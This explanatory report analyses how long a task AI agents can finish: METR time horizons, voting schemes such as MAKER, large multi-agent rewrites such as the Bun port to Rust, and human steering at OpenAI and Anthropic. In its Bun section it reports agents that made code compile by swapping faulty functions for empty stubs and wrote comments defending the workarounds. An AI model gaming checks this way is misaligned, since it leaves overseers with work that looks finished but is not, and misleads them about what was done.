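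The result is uncertain. It assumes, among other things, that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. On the newer suite, nine of ten frontier models showed a clear rise when all tasks were counted, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on. Another possible explanation is that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for AIs from the start, and nothing gets worse along the way. Distinguishing between these explanations requires giving agents the same task at several lengths.

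In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of that kind on a very simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

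The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Removing the old turns reduced the problem, which supports using fresh sessions. But Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were unaffected by planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading agents now generally reason before they act, so this cause of a rising failure rate may matter less for them. An adding exercise also leaves out most of what makes debugging hard, as well as the chance to notice a mistake and undo it.

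A constant rate is thus a reasonable middle assumption for rough calculations, but there is no good evidence that it is exactly right. It is still unclear whether splitting helps without a checker.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success from dividing a task. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1), and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier tests cited in the paper, models working alone usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

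MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which sees only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns one move and the new position, and the next agent receives both. MAKER has no correct answer to check a move against, so it has several agents attempt the same move and counts their answers as votes. It keeps sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

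If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the vote picks the right one is

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

This works only when *p* is above 50%. Below 50%, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. When *p* is 99.9%, a lead of two leaves about one wrong move in a million, and the system solves the whole puzzle about 35% of the time. A lead of three leaves one in a billion, and the system solves the puzzle 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row would be practically zero.

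Voting is affordable because the pieces are so small. For a task of *s* steps, with *m* steps per agent and a cost of *c* per step, the expected total is approximately

```
c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))
```

The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of *s*, so for one-step agents the compute required rises just slightly faster than the length of the task. It rises much more steeply as each agent takes on more steps. Two agents that each take a thousand steps will almost never produce the same thousand answers, so the system has to sample repeatedly to find a match. With *p* at 99% and *k* held fixed, giving each agent 100 steps multiplies the compute by 2.7, and giving it 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 23,000. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from majority voting when a model had to carry out many steps in one go.

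The formula also favours cheap models, because the quantity to minimise is roughly the cost of a step divided by its chance of success. On that basis, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. With a lead of three, the full run had no errors.

Some failures were not independent, even on such uniform steps. The model erred far more often on certain positions than on others, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER therefore discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs of confused reasoning. This left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If a fraction *v* of answers is kept, the cost rises by a factor of 1/*v*.

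The result is good evidence that a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it, but much weaker evidence about time horizons. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance that one move was one step, and they gave every agent a complete method, which was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They also acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle. A programmer would need only a few minutes to write that code, so a million moves may be a short task in METR's sense.

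### When division lengthens a horizon

These gains carry over to ordinary work only if the task can be split into parts. The shop owner's yearly books can be split by month, and the bank's closing balance provides a quick check on each one. The search for the missing forty dollars is harder to split, because checking each month separately may not show whether the months are correct together. A refund entered once in March and again in June can look correct in both months' files, so twelve workers could each pass their own month and the total would still be wrong.

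Checks must also be accurate and quick. In the sixteen-piece example, a checker that accepts one wrong piece in ten lowers the chance of success from 67% to 39%. The automatic tests that come with real software may be no better, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half the fixes that passed them. A person could check more carefully. At the 3.5 minutes METR's maintainers took per attempt, judging 22 attempts would take about 77 minutes, which is worthwhile for sixteen hours of work. But if a person sends back the failures, the result arguably no longer counts as an autonomous success.

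Independent failures are hard to arrange because even different models tend to fail on the same questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models judge how prediction markets should be settled. Each was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right less often than that. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the models shared the same ambiguous or misleading evidence. A retry is more likely to succeed if something has changed, such as the evidence, the tools or the wording of the instructions. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for this reason.

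Finally, someone has to plan how to divide the task. If a planner finds a workable division 70% of the time, the 67% in the example drops to 47%, and repeating the pieces of a bad plan won't recover the difference. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at automating this step, with agents that proposed ways to split a problem in two, voted on the proposals, then did the same for each half. With enough votes, a system built on GPT-4.1 mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers 95% of the time, better than the model alone. But multiplication has a standard method for breaking it into smaller calculations. In a debugging task where each repair exposes the next fault, the planner can't list the pieces at the start.

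## What do very large projects by groups of agents show?

In 2026, several companies used groups of agents to build or rewrite programs that would take people months or years. These projects seem far longer than the time horizons METR has measured. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, yet 16 agents running on it wrote a working compiler. The table compares four projects. The human times are all estimates, because no people did the same work.

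| Project | Estimated human time | Time taken | Cost of the AI | Main checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | many weeks or months | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | compiler test suites and an existing compiler |
| Web browser (Cursor) | months for a team | about a week | trillions of tokens | a judge agent |
| Port of Bun to Rust (Anthropic) | 3 engineers for a year | 11 days | about $165,000 | Bun's own test suite |
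| Port of Copilot's agent software to Rust (GitHub) | a team for a year or two | 14.5 weeks | about $120,000 | automated tests and human review |

### How the agents worked

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler for the language C without internet access. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. There was no lead agent. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a job by adding a text file to a shared folder. After it merged its changes with the others', a new session replaced it. After nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

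Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. At first, each agent could pick a different failed test, but compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for bugs in different files.

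The finished compiler still relied on GCC for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker were buggy. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes frequently broke something else. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, called the compiler a competent textbook implementation, comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

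Cursor, which makes a coding tool, organised its agents in a hierarchy. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Cursor had first tried a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it, according to a summary of Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases*. With hundreds of workers, the system wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Fortune (2026) said such a project could take a human team months.

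A judge agent's approval is weaker evidence than a test suite, because the judge may share the workers' mistakes. In another experiment, described in Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, even code that passed the automatic tests still needed careful review. Agents had spent three weeks moving Cursor's own code to a different web framework, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000.

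Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes about 50 workflows, most of them loops that gave agents files to translate or errors to fix. One agent made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once.

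Sumner spent three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the loops for most of the 11 days. The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, when agents used version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. Later, some agents got the code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stubs, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, which ended the problem within hours.

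Bun's tests, which contained over a million checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could run without changes on the Rust version. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the code once all the tests passed on all six platforms. The tests missed at least 19 bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most involved code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a debugging check also did necessary work, and Rust leaves such checks out of released versions.

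At the hourly rate METR uses for an engineer, three engineers would cost about $860,000 a year, roughly five times Sumner's bill for tokens. That comparison leaves out Sumner's own time.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. It kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The changes were submitted for review in 128 batches, called pull requests. These averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on the automated tests.

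*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds that a team supported the engineer, who estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Sumner also thinks Bun's team would never have done the port by hand. The estimates of human time are therefore for projects that neither company would have given to people.

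### A benchmark that counts the failures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with METR on *MirrorCode*, a more systematic test of large projects. In the test, released in June 2026, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its version against sample tests. To pass, its program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one-third that the agent never sees.

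The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Even the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.

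Opus 4.7 had the highest score at release, 56%, but every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

MirrorCode used a single agent rather than a team, in a simple ReAct scaffold with compaction. The agent could rerun the sample tests without ending its attempt. Its budget was unusually large. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI now allows seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt, more than a thousand times as many tokens as METR gave Opus 4.5.

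The target programs are mostly open source, so the models may have seen the originals in training. Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation for several programs that agents rebuilt, and found signs of it for others that they failed to rebuild. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

The human times are a bigger obstacle to calculating a horizon. For gotree alone, the top of the range is 8.5 times the bottom. That is about three doublings, or about a year of AI progress at one doubling every four months.

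### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt estimated a horizon for large projects in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The estimate covers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models on 1 March between a month and several years, given good elicitation and a budget of about what the human work would cost. This was around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected a ratio of about 4, and now considered a ratio well over 100 plausible.

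Part of the evidence came from Greenblatt's own orchestrator, a scaffold that mostly splits a task into parts for separate agents. Greenblatt tried it on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. This is impressive, but partial progress on a ten-year project doesn't show that the agents could finish a one-year project.

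The results depended heavily on the kind of task but hardly changed when Greenblatt varied the prompts and the scaffold's settings. On an AI research problem where the easy improvements had already been made, the agents achieved between a few days' and just over a week's progress. Their progress was limited mainly by their poor ability to find and choose ideas.

Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. Suppose they are two working years and two working days. On a logistic curve through those points, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about 25%, compared with 43% for GPT-5. Task length would then be a weak predictor of success, and the 50% horizon would be hard to measure precisely, because a rise in the success rate on two-year tasks from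 50% to 55% would lengthen the horizon by two-thirds.

### Why a finished project does not give a horizon

A horizon depends on a success rate, and companies have little reason to publicise projects that fail. Sumner did not at first expect the Bun port to work, and people outside the project might have heard little more about it if it had failed. Suppose 50 teams each attempt a project that would take a person 2,000 hours, or about a year, and only the four that succeed write about it. Readers would see four projects in which agents did a year's work, but the true success rate would be 8%. If success rates fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's do, that would imply a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks.

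Carlini tried the compiler project on the whole Claude 4 series and did report failures. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was better at the project, but repeated attempts at one project cannot show how success falls as tasks get longer.

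The amount of human help matters too. The Bun port succeeded with human help, since Sumner kept correcting the agents' instructions. Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents but redesigned the tests when the agents got stuck, and they might never have built the kernel without the comparison with GCC. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance, then had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going.

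The agents also had unusually good ways to check their work. Bun and Copilot already existed, so the agents could answer most questions about what the new programs should do by checking the old ones. They could use GCC in the same way for the C compiler. Most software projects have no finished version to copy, so someone has to decide what the program should do before anyone can test it.

With a good checker, dividing a task and retrying the parts that fail can greatly lengthen a time horizon. Much of this work was easy to divide. Different agents could take different files from Bun's 1,448, and later different compiler errors from the roughly 16,000 that appeared when the translated files were combined. METR's rule against tasks that can be trivially split would exclude some of this work, but probably not the job of getting the translated files to run as one program.

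Even the human times are not comparable with METR's. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year is for people who already know Bun thoroughly, whereas METR times people who are new to the codebase and therefore slower. It is also unclear what would count as success. A compiler that passes 99% of its tests would fail under MirrorCode's rule that every test must pass.

### What METR's suite may miss

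MirrorCode avoids several of these problems. It counts failures, allows no human help during a run and uses only one agent, yet agents completed work that would probably take people weeks. Teamwork and human repairs therefore can't fully explain why large projects look so much longer than METR's horizons. MirrorCode and most of these projects share a precise goal, plentiful feedback and a large budget, which are more likely explanations.

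Greenblatt attributes most of the gap to the type of task. An agent that can run tests with little effort can keep finding and fixing its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins a project. AI companies can also train models more easily on work that a program can score. Greenblatt thinks better scaffolds would make a moderately big difference on METR's suite, but that real limits of ability would remain.

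Greenblatt thinks scaffolding matters most when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window. This may partly explain why METR found so little difference between scaffolds on shorter work, and why Cursor could not get a single agent to build a browser. But Cursor's experience is not a controlled comparison, and MirrorCode shows that one agent with compaction can complete some very large projects.

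A single time horizon from METR's tasks therefore probably understates what agents can do when rewriting a program that has a thorough test suite, and overstates what they can do in work that depends on judgment. Greenblatt suggests thinking about a separate horizon for each kind of task. These would be more useful, but each would need its own sample of tasks and its own measurements of how long those tasks take people.

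### Is a year of work one long task?

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Greenblatt's post questioned whether the large projects were long tasks. The commenter imagined an unlimited supply of people who each work on a project for a fixed time and then leave, and proposed defining the horizon as the shortest stay that still gets the project done. When rebuilding a program with a test suite, a newcomer can pick one failed test, see how the original program behaves, fix the fault and leave. On this definition, the horizon for Greenblatt's projects might be a few days or a week. The commenter would expect people working this way to write code that is hard to maintain and fails wherever there are no tests, and saw roughly the same problems in the agents' work.

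Greenblatt agreed that a few days was reasonably likely under that definition, but wanted to limit total labour to about 100 times the normal amount, because otherwise a crowd could solve almost anything by brute force. Greenblatt also argued that a one-week horizon of this kind could affect AI research much more than an ordinary one-week horizon, because agents could use it on projects far longer than a week.

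In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reached a similar view in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's 19 longest software tasks should each take people more than eight hours. After that forecast, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours, and thought that agents had probably already passed that on extremely well-specified tasks like the C compiler.

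Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon may start to break down for very long projects. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. They could divide a day's work on a simple game, but the parts would keep affecting one another. A month's work splits fairly well, and teams nearly always divide projects that take years. Most very large software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. There are rare exceptions to this pattern, such as a mathematician spending a year on one conjecture.

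If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from an overall understanding of it that no set of written tasks quite captures. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that don't require that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so the approach could still work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

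One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. If each month of the shop owner's books takes a day, the full year takes one person twelve days but a team of twelve only one day. Finding the missing forty dollars might take the team almost as long as it takes one person, so its measured difficulty would hardly change. Team time would separate the two jobs better than one person's working time does, but it would cost even more to measure, because every attempt would require paying a whole team.

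## How long a task can an AI finish when a person steers it?

Sumner kept correcting the agents that moved Bun to Rust. Many programmers work this way, giving an agent a task, checking the result and pointing out what is wrong. METR's tests allow no corrections, so its time horizons don't measure this kind of work.

An agent that people can steer has two success curves. One counts only autonomous successes, and the other also counts assisted ones, so the second is at least as high at every task length. Suppose the shop owner gives an agent twenty jobs that would each take a bookkeeper six hours. It finishes five with no help, and five more after the owner answers a question or points out a mistake. Its success rate on six-hour jobs is 25% on the first curve and 50% on the second. If both curves fell as gradually as GPT-5's, the agent would have a 50% horizon of six hours with the owner's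 help and just over an hour and a half without it.

The first curve may understate what the agent can do alone, because the owner might have interrupted a job that was going well, out of impatience or to ask for a different layout. If all five interruptions were unnecessary, the agent would have finished ten of the twenty jobs by itself. Assuming the owner's advice never did any harm, the agent's success rate without help is between 25% and 50%, and records of ordinary use can't narrow that range. METR avoids this problem by never interrupting the agent.

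### What the person contributes

A person can give the agent context it lacks, such as a supplier's change of name. They can also divide the task into parts and check each one before the agent goes on. The checking works as it did in the earlier sixteen-piece calculation, where most of the gain came from catching failed pieces and repeating them.

Restarting an agent may matter just as much. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers led by a team at Princeton gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and left them to work alone. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Both stopped with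 more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents ran AI reviews of their own drafts, which identified many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A supervisor could have told them to drop a weak approach and start again with the money they had left. Two papers are a small sample, though. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

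The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight other projects, mostly in biology, in which agents updated or rewrote scientific programs. The agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct, so people's main job shifted from writing code to checking it. To see whether a genetics program rewritten by agents could be trusted, one team ran it and the original on 10,000 short DNA reads from yeast, and the two agreed in more than 99.8% of cases.

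How much steering helps also depends on who does it. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. An assisted horizon measured with such users would probably overestimate the horizon for a beginner using the same model.

### Steering inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents from January to July. Over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting only successes without intervention would therefore have cut the number of successes in that range by more than half. More complex tasks also needed more steering, which suggests that the gap between the success curves with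 and without steering widens as tasks get longer.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about assisted work, so the system's autonomous horizon could still be a few hours.

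OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks and grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the agent could determine. OpenAI's graph omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These exclusions make the figures steadier but less representative. A test can usually show whether a bug fix works, but nobody may know for months whether a plan for a new experiment was any good. The excluded tasks probably include many that depend on judgment, where agents tend to be weaker, so the success rate across everything the researchers asked for may have been lower.

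*Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up that OpenAI published in November with the same main title, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

Unlike the November success rates, the September ones include assisted tasks. OpenAI also updated its method between September and November. Doubling the 35% would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how often agents succeeded with help, even though about half of the successes in September's report involved some.

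OpenAI warned that some of the rise from March to October may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, rather than better agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Such changes could matter a lot because success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

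Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring and that last kind of coding. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. In its September report, OpenAI noted a marked increase in the use of agents for monitoring. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower the success rate. The data could therefore overstate or understate the agents' progress.

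Deciding when a task is over is also difficult. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake the next day and fixes it by hand, a classifier given only the original session could record an autonomous success.

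### Chats and automated requests at Anthropic

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compares work that people can steer with work that programs send to Claude automatically. It uses a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million records from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. All date from one week in November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

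Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded. Appel and colleagues then sorted the tasks into the categories of O\*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and fitted a straight line relating success to the estimated human time.

| | Claude.ai chats | API requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
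| Average time for a person with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which the line reaches 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets users correct mistakes. This is plausible, but the fivefold difference in the last row doesn't measure what the users added.

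Claude's users choose which tasks to give it and can avoid those they expect it to fail, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. The users' success rates may therefore be higher than Claude would achieve on a fixed set. Appel and colleagues point out that the choice probably works differently on the API and in chat. Companies use the API for tasks that suit automation, while chat users bring tasks that benefit from some back-and-forth. Users may also respond to a better model by giving it harder versions of the same tasks, in which case the horizon might not rise.

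The API figure isn't an autonomous horizon in METR's sense either, because each API record contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If an agent needed forty requests to find the shop owner's missing forty dollars, the data would contain up to forty separate exchanges, with nothing to link them. Not all the chats are steered, since in about a third of them the user handed over the task with minimal back-and-forth.

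The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation along a line that falls very slowly as tasks get longer. If the success rate drops from roughly 67% at three hours to 50% at 19, it falls by about one percentage point per hour. Overestimating its own success rate by 5 points would then have led Claude to add about five hours to the horizon.

Even the 3.5-hour figure looks unreliable. The average API request would have taken a person only 1.7 hours, yet the success rate across all requests was just below 50%. The fitted line gives a higher success rate at 1.7 hours, presumably because it is based on averages for each kind of task, so a common kind with a low success rate counts for less than it does in the overall rate. Appel and colleagues' data are good evidence that Claude was useful on tasks of several hours, with and without a conversation, but poor evidence of how much conversation lengthened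 the tasks it could finish.

### Naam's sixteen minutes and nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam bases the criticism of benchmarks mentioned earlier on company data of this kind, with 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Google's chart, published with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, covers only one period. The blogger Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page report on how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind. That report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

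Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps rely on projected 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. These are Naam's estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than METR measurements. Naam assumes that every five points on the index double the 80% horizon. If that relationship were off by five points for the latest models, the gaps would be half or twice as large.

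Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted. This argument depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The table uses a logistic curve for each month, drawn through the two success rates OpenAI published. These rates are placed at 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the geometric midpoints of their task-length ranges.

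| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon on the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these curves, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend of about four months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. Both horizons are rough estimates, especially the 80% one, which is far shorter than any task used to calculate it. Still, the 80% horizon can grow slowly while agents improve rapidly on work that takes several hours.

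An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. METR's tasks have clear goals, but people at work sometimes ask for things that are unclear or impossible. The next table starts from the October curve and adds a share of requests that always fail, whatever their length.

| Requests that always fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
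| 5% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 15% | 1 hour 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 2 minutes | none |

If one request in five is impossible to complete, the agent has no 80% horizon, even if it does nearly everything else correctly. Naam adjusted for failures like these and found that the main conclusions did not change much. But an error of 5 percentage points in the adjustment could halve or double the result.

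Part of the remaining gap comes from whether tasks are measured by how long they take experts or newcomers. If the company data reflect experts' times, adjusting for the full tenfold difference in speed that Naam allows for would reduce the gaps to about 3-fold for OpenAI and 4-fold for Google.

On a curve as flat as October's, a 3-fold gap in task length corresponds to a modest difference in success rate. The rest of the gap would close if one in five of METR's successes counted as a failure by OpenAI's standards, which would turn an 80% success rate at a given task length into about 64%. If experts were only three times as fast, the gap would still be 11-fold, and more than four in ten of METR's successes would have to count as failures.

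Stricter standards could account for losses of that size, since maintainers would have rejected about half the passing fixes in METR's study. Also, when a researcher stops an agent to change a detail, a task the agent might have finished alone becomes an assisted success. Missing context could add to the losses, because METR's instructions have to make sense to a newcomer, while a colleague's one-line request might make sense only to someone who was at last week's meeting.

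The kinds of task also differ, though it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the result. Researchers ask for a lot of routine monitoring, which agents do well, and for code in large internal systems, which agents do much less well. No one has run the same agents on matched samples of researchers' requests and the tasks in METR's suite.

Naam is therefore right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a manager can hand over nine-hour jobs and expect four out of five to be finished. The case against the benchmarks themselves is weaker. Naam allows that they may be accurate for the tasks they contain, and differences in timing and in the definition of success could plausibly explain most of the 33-fold gap. The argument that real progress has been far slower than the benchmarks imply is weaker still, because it relies on the task length at which 80% of attempts succeed, which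 barely changed while the success rate on longer tasks more than doubled.

### What a fair measure has to record

A record of human steering should include what the person told the agent as well as how often, because the number of interventions, though the easiest thing to count, can mislead. If the shop owner types "keep going" five times, the agent gets almost no help, whereas a single message saying that the error is a refund entered in both March and June solves the whole problem.

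It should also include the minutes the person spent, counting the time needed to read the agent's work and notice problems. Judging by OpenAI's figures, these minutes are often few. In October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 46 hours of agent work. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have only about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work must therefore run with little or no supervision, even if a person steps in at some point during most of the longer successful tasks.

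An evaluator who records how many minutes a person spends helping could report an assisted horizon for a fixed amount of help, such as the task length at which the AI completes half the tasks with at most ten minutes of a person's time. Without such a limit, the horizon has no ceiling, because a patient enough expert could dictate the whole solution.

Finally, the record should also show what the same person could have done alone in that time. Suppose a job would take a newcomer six hours, but the shop owner, who knows the books, could do it in 36 minutes. If the owner spends 40 minutes steering the agent, the job counts as an assisted success on a six-hour task, even though the owner would have finished sooner by hand.

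Appel and colleagues' classifier estimated that users could have done 88% of the tasks in Claude.ai chats by themselves, and 82% of those in software development. The AI's main benefit on these tasks is the time it saves, so a success rate alone is a poor measure of how useful it was. Users' preferences are informative, but they can't replace a comparison of work done with and without the AI. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have had the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, but the poll didn't measure how much any of them would have finished alone.

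Anthropic compared people working with AI, people working without it, and AI working alone in tests with a four-legged robot, described in Import AI. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks by itself, but people with access to it were about twice as effective as people without it, and finished the complete set in 181 minutes. A test of the model alone would not have measured this benefit. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Working with a person on those tasks would probably have slowed it down.

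## Should the score belong to the model or to the system around it?

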